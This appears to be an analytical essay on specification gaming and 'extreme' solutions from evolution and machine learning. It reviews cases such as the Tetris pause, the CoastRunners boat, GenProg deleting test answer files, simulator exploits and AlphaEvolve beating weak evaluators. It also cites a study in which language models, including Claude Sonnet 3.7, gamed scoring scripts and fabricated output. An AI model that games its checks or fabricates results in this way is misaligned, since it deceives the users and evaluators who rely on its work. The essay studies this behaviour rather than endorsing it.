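# How Extreme Are the Surprising Solutions Found by Evolution and Machine Learning?

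## What does it mean to call a solution extreme?

Optimisation is the search for whatever scores highest on some measure. Engineers use it to design lenses and circuits, and programmers use it to train game-playing software and chatbots. Natural selection does something similar to living things, without a designer. People who run such searches on computers have long shared stories about results they didn't plan. In one, simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve to walk instead grew tall and fell over. In another, a game-playing program paused the game forever so that it never lost. Writers on AI safety often cite these stories as evidence that a powerful optimiser will produce extreme solutions. Whether the stories support that claim depends on what "extreme" means, and the word has at least three meanings here.

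### Optimisers, objectives and search spaces

An *optimiser* is any process that searches for high scores, whether by evolution, training or planning. The *objective* is the score. The *search space* is everything the process could produce, including things no designer has thought of.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) defines the search space as a set X and the objective as a function f that gives each member of X a number. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) defines the optimiser as a rule that takes the points tried so far, together with their scores, and returns a new point to try. For a legged robot, X might be the set of all possible settings of the motor controller, and f(x) the distance the robot covers before it falls over.

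This setup does not include what the designer wanted. Designers usually have a family of solutions in mind, the *intended class*, but hardly ever write it down. For the robot, this class consists of various ways of stepping along on its legs. The function f assigns a value to every x, whether or not x is in the intended class, and the optimiser uses only those values.

A genetic algorithm searches by copying, varying and selecting. The program starts with a population of candidates, often random ones, and scores each with the objective, called the fitness function in this field. It copies the high scorers with small random changes, often mixing parts from two parents, then scores the new generation and repeats the process. With the robot, the controllers that travelled farthest supply the next batch. No step involves any understanding of walking, yet the method is vastly better than guessing.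 The biologist Richard Dawkins bred a 28-character line of Shakespeare from random letters in 43 generations, although there are about 10^40 strings of that length. Some experiments have no fitness function at all. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes how small self-copying programs can instead compete for memory and processor time, much as organisms compete for food.

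Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. Sutton and Barto, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on the subject, describe it as learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward. The learner has a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. After each action it receives a reward, and the policy shifts towards actions that led to more reward, including reward that arrives many steps later. Nobody labels the right action in advance, so the learner has to try actions it has not tried before. The reward function is the objective, and the possible policies are the search space. Sutton and Barto describe evolutionary methods in the same terms. These methods run many fixed policies, keep the ones that earned the most reward, vary them and repeat the process. The main difference is that a reinforcement learner can adjust its policy during a trial, while evolutionary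 methods change policies only between trials.

Either method can produce a solution that satisfies the literal objective but not the intended outcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this *specification gaming*. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down. A solution that scores well by using a fault in the simulator, the test or the scoring is an *exploit*.

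Language models game their specifications too. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. Every frontier model they tested did so at least some of the time in most of the settings. They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning, and in every pair the later model gamed more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. In one setting, the model received a batch of small tasks in text files, with one file left empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, which checked little beyond the format of the answers, and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. The summary was dishonest and useless, but it doesn't seem extreme.

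### Surprise, and whose it is

Most of the well-known stories come from people who were surprised. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those expectations came from intuition, past experience or theory. They add that surprise in this sense is subjective and depends on the experimenter. The same result may baffle a newcomer and bore someone who has run similar searches for twenty years.

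People can be surprised by a program they wrote themselves, because the only way to learn what many programs will do is to run them, even when every instruction is clear. Lehman and colleagues also warn that once someone has explained a trick, readers tend to think they would have seen it coming.

Their article prints 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. That is good evidence that surprises happen across many kinds of experiment. It is no guide to how often a given search ends in one, since nobody sent in the uneventful runs. The anecdotes fall into four categories:

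- Misspecified fitness functions, where the score and the experimenter's wishes came apart. The creatures that fell over belong here, because their score was average speed over the ground and a tall body picks up speed as it topples.
- Unintended debugging, where the search made use of a fault in software or hardware that nobody knew about. The physics simulator for some virtual swimmers calculated motion in steps, by a simple method that grew inaccurate when things moved fast. Swimmers that twitched small body parts very quickly built up these errors and got pushed along for free.
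- Exceeded experimenter expectations, where the solution was legitimate and simply better, or neater, than anyone thought likely. A digital organism with no means of sensing the end of a food trail evolved a step counter and stopped in exactly the right place.
- Convergence with biology, where the software arrived at something already familiar from nature, such as parasites that copy themselves by running a neighbour's code.

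These headings sort the stories by where the experimenter's understanding was wrong, not by how large a solution was or its effects outside the computer. They also do not separate good outcomes from bad very cleanly. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol, and they say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of novelty apart.

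### Edge instantiation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has a quite different idea of extremity. In *Edge instantiation* (last edited in 2016), he hypothesizes that for most objectives people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution will lie at an edge of the solution space that is a "weird extreme" from a human point of view. A designer wants an ordinary X and writes a scoring function that seems to favour X, but the highest-scoring solution is a very unnatural X, or not an X at all.

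The standard illustration began in 2001, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then basing the values of more intelligent machines on what the first machines had learned. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful machine of this kind would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiling faces.

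Suppose the objective increases with the number of smiles, and the machine has a quantity M of matter to work with. If each face uses an amount m, the machine can make M/m faces, so it makes the most when m is as small as it can be while the thing still counts as a smile. Size is driven to its minimum even though it isn't part of the objective. This is an instance of a more general remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about what happens to quantities that an objective leaves free. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from ambiguity. A machine that picked at random from everything that passes for a smile might pick something odd, but the oddness would have no pattern, whereas maximising the count always favours the smallest face available.

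Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than any human and would certainly not be fooled by molecular pictures. In an emailed reply to Hibbard (2006), Yudkowsky objected to the word "fooled". He argued that people tend to measure stupidity by distance from their own aims, and that a machine that classifies the molecular faces as smiles has made a mistake only by comparison with what its programmers wanted. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* illustrates the point with a toy set of training pictures: smiles on one side, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car on the other. One concept of "smile" that fits these pictures includes molecular faces and another excludes them. Because both fit, which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises.

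In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky expects disaster even if the machine learns exactly Hibbard's own concept of a human smile. With advanced enough technology, it could fix a real face into a permanent smile and manufacture copies, which would yield far more smiles than cheering people up. The scenario therefore has two separate problems, a concept that may be too broad and no limit on the number of smiles it counts, and correcting the first would not fix the second.

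This is a thought experiment. It assumes a machine that can rearrange matter more or less at will, and an objective under which more smiles are always better. Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how a very capable learner would interpret cases unlike anything in its training, and the thought experiment assumes an answer. It does show clearly how maximizing an objective *could* produce a grotesque result without any malice or malfunction.

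People use "extreme" to describe both a machine that converts everything within reach into microscopic faces and a program that pauses its game. The program only presses a button that every player has, and it changes nothing outside the game. About all the two solutions have in common is that neither was what its designer had in mind.

### Three senses of the word

A solution is *extreme relative to expectations* when it is very different from the kind of solution its designers intended, whatever its size or effects. Lehman and colleagues describe small two-wheeled robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built and evolved to drive towards a light. Watson and Ficici wondered whether evolution would find a well-known steering scheme. Some of the robots backed into the light while facing the dark.

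A solution is *extreme in value* when some measurable quantity, such as a thickness or a force, is at or near the limit of what the problem allows. One evolved optical system in the same collection beat earlier designs by a factor of two and met its formal specification, but it contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. This sense is most useful for quantities other than the score, because every competent optimiser drives the score up. If a high score were enough, every good solution would count as extreme.

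A solution is *extreme in effect* when it causes large or irreversible change in the world outside the task. The smiling faces are the obvious example, though they are imaginary. The 20-metre lens existed only as a design, so it had no such effect.

A solution can have any combination of these properties, or none. The table adds two invented cases to the ones above because collections of surprising results leave out anything that went as planned.

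| Solution | Relative to expectations | In value | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that reverses into the light | yes | no | no |
| Lens more than 20 metres thick | yes | yes | no |
| Space full of tiny smiling faces (imagined) | yes | yes | yes |
| Bicycle frame with the thinnest walls the rules permit, just as its engineers expected (invented) | no | yes | no |
| Dam of ordinary height, in the valley the planners had already marked, that displaces a town (invented) | no | no | yes |

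Yudkowsky draws part of this distinction too, noting that not every strange thing that is "technically an X" has an extreme causal impact. Other writers switch between the senses without acknowledging it. For example, people often use stories about surprising solutions to argue that stronger optimisers will do worse. That conclusion is a prediction about effects, so the argument needs some further premise linking surprise to effects.

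The table leaves out solutions that are unexpected, ordinary in every measurable respect, and still very damaging. In a small-scale example from Lehman and colleagues, researchers were evolving repairs to a faulty program and scoring each candidate by how closely its output matched stored answers. One candidate deleted the answer files, and because of how the test worked, every candidate then got a perfect score. Deleting a file is an everyday operation, but how much it matters depends on what was in the file and whether anyone kept a copy.

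## How physically unusual were the best-known cases?

The deleted answer files are one of a handful of cases that people often bring up. Most retellings run to a sentence or two and leave out what the program did, what the people running it expected, and whether anything changed outside the test. With those details included, most of the cases look physically very ordinary.

### The program that paused Tetris

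*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console. The paper appeared on 1 April at a tongue-in-cheek conference, but the program is real. It runs each game in an emulator, which is software that imitates the console. This lets the program save the exact state of a game, try some button presses, and return to the saved state, so it can check where a move leads before committing to it.

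Murphy played each game briefly and recorded the session. The program, which had no description of the games, then looked for values in the console's memory that went up during the recording. The console has only 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and games usually keep important facts, such as the score or the number of lives, at fixed places in it. Murphy's working assumption was that doing well in a game makes some of these numbers rise.

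A single number does not always track progress. In Super Mario Bros. the player goes from World 1-4 to World 2-1, so the level number falls from 4 to 1 even though the player has progressed. The program handled this by comparing the values at a list of memory locations the way a dictionary orders words. Given a list of locations L1, L2, ..., Lk, memory state A ranks below memory state B if A has the smaller value at the first location where they differ. With the world number first and the level number second, (1, 4) ranks below (2, 1), so the move counts as progress.

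The program searched for lists whose ranking never fell during the stretch of recording it was examining. It built some from the whole recording, some from each tenth of it, and others from snapshots at wide intervals. The variety was necessary because Mario sometimes has to step backwards around an obstacle, and a list that tracks his position would fail if it had to hold at every frame. The program then weighted each list by how far its ranking rose from the start of the recording to the end, and used the weighted lists together as its objective.

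The program then searched for button presses that scored well. The controller has eight buttons, which gives 2^8 = 256 combinations for each frame, and the console runs at about 60 frames a second. Murphy first tried picking the best-scoring combination one frame at a time, but at best Mario twitched on the spot. The version that worked again used the human player's recorded button presses. It cut them into ten-frame chunks and built its plans mostly from those chunks, using the common ones more often.

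At any moment the program held 40 plans, each between 50 and 800 frames long. To choose its next move, it went through these steps:

1. It took the first ten frames of each plan as a candidate move and ran that move in the emulator.
2. From the state where each candidate ended, it ran the remaining plans to see where they led.
3. It gave the candidate credit for every continuation in which the objective rose. Continuations in which the objective fell did not count against it.
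4. It committed to the candidate with the most credit, discarded some of the worst plans, replaced others with altered copies of the best one, and started again.

An hour of this on a fast desktop computer produced about 16 seconds of play.

The search could press start because Murphy had pressed it in his recordings. On this console, the same button gets a player past the title screen and pauses the game. Bubble Bobble needs two presses of start before play begins, and Tetris has several screens of menus, so the recordings of both games contained start presses. These went into the stock of chunks with everything else, and the search treated them like any other button press.

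The program played Tetris terribly and didn't complete a single line. Murphy judged its placement of pieces worse than random, perhaps because the game awards a few points for each piece that lands, so piling them up quickly looked like progress. When the pile was so high that the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused the game and left it paused.

The program's objective had no term for losing, so the common explanation that it paused to avoid losing describes the result but not the objective. In other games, the same program lost lives needlessly. Mario finished one level cleanly and then jumped into the first pit of the next. Murphy believes he did so because restarting lost so little progress and the objective did not include the number of lives. In Bubble Bobble, the dinosaur wasted its early lives, apparently because dying was a fast way back to its starting corner.

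The program also paused Bubble Bobble, and that pause is better explained. When the dinosaur was in trouble on its last life, the program paused the game for about a thousand frames, or roughly 17 seconds, until it happened to find a promising plan. It then unpaused and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy suggests that a paused game probably looked like modest progress because some memory values, such as the current position in the music, kept advancing.

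For Tetris, Murphy writes only that the end was near and the program paused, and does not offer that explanation. The objective the program learned for Tetris did seem to include some frame counters, which rise steadily whatever the player does. If those counters kept running during a pause, the same explanation would fit, because a paused game would have scored better on that objective than a finished one. I think only the part about the counters is likely, and the paper does not settle the question.

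The Tetris pause was memorable for its timing, but physically very little happened. The program pressed a button that a human had pressed in the recording, and the picture stopped moving. Nothing changed outside the emulator. Pausing wasn't rare, either. Murphy complains that whenever the start button was among the chunks of recorded input, it kept showing up in play in annoying ways, though he was reluctant to ban it.

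The program also chose its moves by planning, not by training on thousands of games of Tetris. It learned an objective from one short recording, then looked ahead in the emulator for button presses that would raise the objective's value. The pause is therefore evidence about what happens when a program plans with a crude objective, and much weaker evidence about what a program learns from training.

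### The creatures that fell over

The search could take Karl Sims's creatures to much greater extremes because it could change their body size. In 1994, Sims evolved virtual animals made of connected blocks, with a small neural network driving the joints. Their bodies, including their height, evolved along with the controllers. He scored land creatures on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the hope was for clever limbs or snakelike motion, but evolution produced the rigid towers that toppled over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

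A rough calculation shows why this paid. Take a uniform tower of height H metres whose foot stays put as it topples. Its centre of mass starts H/2 above the foot and ends up H/2 to one side of it. Over ten seconds that gives an average speed of

(H/2) / 10 = H/20 metres per second.

A 2-metre tower scores 0.1 metres per second without taking a step, which a mediocre walker could beat, but a 20-metre tower scores 1 metre per second, a slow human walking pace.

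Doubling the tower's height doubles the score, as long as the tower lands before the trial ends. A 20-metre tower that starts one degree off vertical takes about six seconds to fall. The fall time grows only with the square root of the height, so a tower more than 50 metres tall could still land in time.

Falling over is an ordinary motion and, unlike the twitching of the virtual swimmers, needs no fault in the simulator. The creatures' height could be more extreme, because the way Sims measured speed kept favouring taller bodies and so pushed height towards a limit. The anecdote gives no heights, so it is unclear how tall the creatures became.

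Sims removed the advantage of falling over by letting each simulated creature collapse before measuring its movement. The simulator ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. Later runs produced creatures that shuffled, hobbled, hopped and crawled like inchworms. In a follow-up contest, also simulated, pairs of creatures competed for a cube, and Sims made the taller ones start further back so that they couldn't win by toppling onto it.

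### The boat and the brick

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for completing the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect racing ability and included the game in an internal benchmark.

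The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

That score is good but not extreme, and the boat earned it by going round in circles. OpenAI called the behaviour harmless and amusing in the context of a video game, and presented it as an example of how hard it is to capture what people want in a reward.

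Retellings have also obscured where the reward came from. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, which rewards partial progress to make a task easier to learn, but OpenAI says they were the game's own score. That score was good enough for human players, who mostly want to finish the race anyway.

Shaping rewards caused the trouble with the Lego block. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated arm 7.5 seconds to stack one Duplo brick on another. Rewarding only a finished stack failed because random movements almost never produce one, so they added smaller shaping rewards for the steps along the way. In the published version, an agent could earn 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for raising it at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for completing the stack.

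While Popov and colleagues were designing their rewards, an agent flipped over a simulated toy brick. They explain that the reward for grasping used the wrong reference point on the brick, so turning it over counted as picking it up. The flip left the brick's underside about one brick's height above the table.

The paper mentions the flip in a single sentence, alongside two other failures. In one, the agent gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. All three failures came from badly designed rewards, but an arm that just holds a brick is less memorable. The finished system stacked the bricks as intended in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

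### The programs that GenProg repaired

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, ran real programs on real computers, so it could do more damage than a boat in a video game. A user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, including at least one that the program fails. GenProg makes variants by deleting, copying and rearranging the program's existing code, breeds from the variants that pass the most tests, and stops when one passes them all.

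*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by the project's creators, notes that the repairs usually alter only one or two lines. It also stresses that tests are a partial specification, so someone can always write a program that passes them and still fails at whatever they leave out.

*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) lists examples of this in practice. One early subject was a small web server with a security hole in POST, the command browsers use to send data. The five tests covered things like fetching a page, and GenProg closed the hole by removing POST altogether. With a sixth test, it produced a high-quality repair.

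The better-known cases follow the same pattern. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's version always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. GenProg also produced the variant that deleted the answer files and gave no output of its own. Other variants slept forever. The test set-up limited processor time to guard against endless loops, but a sleeping program uses almost none.

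Some of these solutions are extreme in value, since an empty list is the shortest possible and a program that never finishes has the longest possible running time. But this kind of extreme is easy to reach because it comes from doing nothing. A search that can delete code will presumably never be far from a program that does less. Weimer now advises people who write tests to check whether an empty program or an infinite loop could pass them, which suggests that solutions of this kind soon stop being surprising.

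A repair that removes some of a program's functionality is sometimes acceptable. Le Goues and colleagues recall an experiment on a web server with a flaw in a text-replacement function. GenProg's repair could fix the flaw while disabling single-character replacements. When they replayed 12,000 past requests, the share of responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero.

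GenProg is also the only case with clear effects outside a test. Weimer reports that some variants killed the command shell that had launched them, and others used up so much memory that the operating system began killing processes, including GenProg itself. Other variants emailed the developers so often that Amazon, which was renting servers to the team, warned the developers that they looked like spammers.

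These effects were small and may have had little to do with high scores. Weimer does not report that any of these variants passed its tests, and some may have been random failures that the search ran once and discarded. The variants could have these effects because they ran with access to email and other processes, which Murphy's emulated console did not give its player.

### Rating the cases

Nearly every case is extreme relative to expectations, which is how it became famous. Ratings for value take more judgement, because some quantity can always be found at its limit. The boat finished no races and the Tetris program cleared no lines, but counting those zeros would make every failed task extreme. The table therefore covers only what each program did, not what it failed to do.

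| Case | Relative to expectations | In value | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris program that stayed paused | yes | only in the length of the pause | no |
| Sims's falling creatures | yes | probably, in height | no |
| Boat that circled for points | yes | no | no |
| Flipped Lego block | yes | no | no |
| GenProg: empty list | yes | yes, but trivially | no |
| GenProg: deleted answer files | yes | no | no, the loss was confined to test files |
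| GenProg: endless sleep | yes | only in running time | no |
| GenProg: repeated emails | yes | unclear, as the number is unknown | slight, but outside the test |

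## When is a solution extreme in itself?

Some solutions are extreme in themselves, not just unexpected. The paused game and the circling boat seem much less extreme once someone has explained them, but a lens 20 metres thick remains extreme even after the explanation. There is a general reason to expect optimisers to produce solutions like the lens.

### Quantities that the objective leaves out

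Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, gave the best-known statement of that reason in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. In slides from a talk, Russell makes the same point about human values, saying that the best policy often pushes values to extremes if the objective omits them.

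A small resource problem shows why. Suppose a farmer has 10 hectares of land, x of them wheat and y of them woodland, and the objective counts only the wheat:

maximise x, subject to x + y = 10 and y ≥ 0.

Since x = 10 − y, each hectare of woodland leaves one less hectare for wheat, and the best solution is x = 10 and y = 0. Although the objective includes no penalty for trees, they disappear because they take up land that could grow wheat.

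This solution is extreme in value, because y is as low as the problem allows, but it is not surprising. "Unconstrained" is also a slightly misleading word, because the objective does not include y. The constraint ties y to x, and without that tie, optimization would not push y down.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general version. They imagine a person who cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot whose objective (the proxy) covers only J of them, where J is less than L. They assume that:

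- the person always prefers more of each attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes;
- more of any attribute uses up more of a limited resource;
- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
- the robot carries on until the proxy is as high as it can go.

If this process settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

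That result alone doesn't establish harm, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may not even be bad. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), so the site's value is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which they represent as A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. The proxy includes only A and B, which are easier to measure.

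Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero and that the site starts with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7, for a value of 16. As the optimiser moves resources from C and D to A and B, the value rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, with A and B at about 7.1 and C and D at zero, which leaves the site worse off than at the start. A site that started with a value of 10 would still have gained.

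The damage is limited when attributes cannot fall below zero, but a second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. Its main condition is that, for any level of value, all the possible states that reach that level lie within a bounded region. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each extra unit of advertising revenue adds less value while the losses elsewhere keep growing. When the condition holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising the proxy eventually pushes the person's value below any given level, whatever method the robot uses.

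### When the tendency fails

The theorems assume that every attribute uses up some of the resource, but many don't. The colour of the farmer's tractor has no effect on the wheat harvest, so every colour scores the same. An optimiser that searched over tractor colours as well as land would end up with the colour it started from or one it reached by chance.

Other omitted quantities help the objective. Suppose woodland shelters the crop, so that each hectare of trees raises the yield of every hectare of wheat by a quarter. The harvest is then

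(10 − y) × (1 + y/4),

which is 10 when y = 0 but reaches 12.25 when y = 3. The best farm now has three hectares of woodland, well inside the permitted range, even though the objective still doesn't mention trees.

A quantity goes up if increasing it keeps helping and has few drawbacks. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Typical creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres. Occasionally, a run produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then measured the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures now scored nearly ten times as well as before. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Neither scoring method took body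 height into account, and taller bodies scored better under both.

The tendency also seems to fail when the objective is to produce an ordinary amount of something. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell's remark, describes a hypothetical machine that makes widgets. It could make 10 by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, 10,000 by dominating the industry, or 10^60 by taking over the universe. A machine that maximises the number has a reason to choose the last option, but one with a target of 15 could apparently just use the efficient methods.

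But random events make output vary. If v is the number of widgets and the score is −(v − 15)², the expected score is

−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²,

where E(v) is the average output and var(v) measures how much it fluctuates. Once the average is 15, the only way to score higher is to reduce the fluctuation, ideally to zero. The essay argues that this would give a machine a reason to build spare capacity, control its suppliers and remove people who might interfere.

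The algebra is correct, but it shows only which outcomes score higher. If ordinary production averages 15 with a standard deviation of 2, its expected score is −4, and a perfect score is 0. Whether a machine would do anything drastic to gain those last 4 points depends on what it is able to do and whether the objective takes the downsides into account. The search would also have to reach such a solution. The theorems describe optimisation that runs to completion, but an evolutionary run ends when the experimenter runs out of time or decides to stop.

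### The lens, the carbon atoms and the aircraft brake

Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved the optical system with the 20-metre-thick lens. It beat designs from two families that an earlier, non-evolutionary algorithm had picked out as probably the best possible. Russell's remark explains the thickness if thicker glass improved the score. If thickness made no difference, the search may have arrived at 20 metres by chance, since the specification didn't rule it out. Lehman and colleagues don't say which was the case, or how thick a lens the specification allowed. Twenty metres is extreme compared with real lenses, but it may have been far from the problem's limit.

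The carbon case is clearer. William Punch worked with physicists who hoped to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, something like the hollow cage known as a buckyball. They supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the search looked for arrangements with low energy under that model. It put all the atoms at the same point. No distance can be smaller than zero, so this solution is extreme in value. Real atoms strongly repel each other at very short range, but the model did not properly handle atoms in the same place, and patching that fault only exposed another.

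A faulty score can lead to absurd solutions in which no single quantity is at an extreme. In a related anecdote, Marc Schoenauer and colleagues tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. Their search found layouts that scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data would accept them, because they were chaotic piles of angular rocks.

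The aircraft brake was extreme for a different reason. In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to stop aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Each aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but the search almost immediately produced nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers.

The cause was an overflow. A computer stores each number in a fixed amount of space, and a number that is too big can roll over to zero. With 16 binary digits, for example, the largest whole number is 65,535, and adding 1 gives 0. Some of the evolved controllers produced a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero. This counted as no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so those controllers earned a perfect score.

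Russell's remark doesn't cover this case, because the objective did include force and rewarded gentle braking. The force became enormous because the simulator's arithmetic turned the worst possible value into the best one.

### Free energy from a physics engine

The virtual swimmers that moved by twitching also relied on numerical errors in the simulation. Sims's simulator first used the Euler method, which treats the current speeds and forces as constant for a short time h, calculates where everything will be at the end of that time, and repeats.

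For a body part that swings back and forth, this is always slightly wrong. As the part swings outwards, the force pulling it back grows, but the calculation uses the weaker force from the start of the step. The part therefore travels too far and gains energy that nothing supplied. In the simplest case, a swinging part with no friction, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (ωh)²,

where ω measures how fast the part swings. Let h be a hundredth of a second. A part that swings once every six seconds or so (ω = 1) gains about 1 percent in a second, which is hardly noticeable. A part that twitches a little over three times a second (ω = 20) has about 50 times its original energy after one second.

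Sims's creatures were more complicated than this, but the example shows why fast twitching worked. Sims also bred creatures to jump, and some evolved to exploit a fault in the collision code. When they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw them into the air.

Nick Cheney's soft robots, made of many small cells, took advantage of a shortcut that was meant to save computing time. The simulator guessed how finely it needed to divide time from the number of cells in the robot. It treated large bodies as less stable and gave them short time steps, while small bodies got long ones. The exploit worked like this:

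1. Evolution reduced the robot's body to only a few cells, so the simulator used a long time step.
2. During one step, the lowest cells moved down into the ground. The simulator checked for collisions only between steps, so it did not stop them at the surface. A cell that falls at 1 metre per second moves a millimetre in a thousandth of a second, but a centimetre in a hundredth.
3. At the next check, the simulator found cells inside the ground and pushed them upwards to correct the error.
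4. The push gave the robot energy that it had not spent. The robot bounced, sank in again and got another push.

The resulting robot vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. The team fixed this by adding damping where robots touched the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how the simulator chose its time step. Although body size wasn't part of the objective, it fell because it controlled the time step, which nobody had thought of as part of the robot's design.

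### An extreme number and an ordinary event

In each of these cases, a thickness, distance, force or rate of twitching is extreme inside the model. Outside the model, a computer did some arithmetic and stored the result. Calculating an enormous force takes about as much electricity as calculating a small one, and no real carbon atoms moved. A solution can therefore have an extreme value within a model and no unusual effect outside it.

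This changes if someone builds the design, although the consequences vary. The lens could be built, but even one only 10 centimetres across would contain about 400 kilograms of glass, which would make it expensive and impractical but not dangerous. Nobody could build the carbon structure, because the atoms would push each other apart. The twitching swimmers and soft robots got their advantage from errors in the simulator, so real copies would lose it. A real swimmer would mostly waste its battery, since water doesn't move in time steps, and a real soft robot would probably quiver on the spot.

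The brake is the dangerous solution because, on a real carrier, the force would not roll over to zero. The controller would press on the drums as hard as the machinery allowed, straining the cable, the aircraft or the pilot. The severity would depend on the real brake's maximum pressure, which is unrelated to the simulated number.

An extreme number can also have effects before anyone builds anything, if another system acts on it. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe tournament on an infinite board. One entry, a neural network, evolved to make moves at very distant coordinates straight away, which won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. The harm was limited to the crashed student programs.

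### Recent searches in mathematics

Search systems built since the 1990s run into these faults too. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, evolves computer programs. A language model rewrites the better programs in a population, and an automatic evaluator scores the new versions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

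One of them was an old puzzle about how far a stack of n identical blocks can lean over the edge of a table. The answer is

½ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n)

block widths, or about 1.14 widths for five blocks. AlphaEvolve found the general solution after one or two iterations. In the best arrangement, the blocks above each block balance exactly on its edge. The evaluator allowed a tiny tolerance for rounding errors, and the winning program kept the whole stack from tipping off the table by just twice that tolerance. This is extreme in value, and it is also the correct answer, which mathematicians have known for a long time. Anyone who built the stack would see it collapse at the slightest touch.

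The same project also produced real exploits. The first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The score was the smallest overlap for any shift between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the function's total area. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas numerically. Every run eventually produced a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

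Irregularity could do this if a program measured a function's height at every tenth of a unit and assumed that the height stayed the same in between. A function with narrow spikes at exactly those points would appear to have a large area when it had almost none. Georgiev and colleagues say that they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which have no detail between the measured points.

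But an irregular solution can be legitimate. For a similar problem restricted to step functions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known value from about 0.90 to 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. The function is so jagged that it is difficult to plot, and it looks at least as strange as an exploit, but its score is genuine.

Another strange result came from a mistake by the mathematicians. They believed they knew exactly which pairs of numbers satisfied a certain inequality about polynomials, but AlphaEvolve's results suggested that the set was larger. They had required the roots of the polynomial to add up to zero and had overlooked a consequence of that condition. They then conjectured two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

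Weak checkers caused trouble elsewhere in the project. Some tested only selected points to check that a function was positive, and some relied on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. For one problem, the team compared a fast checker that used rounded decimals with a slower one that used exact fractions.

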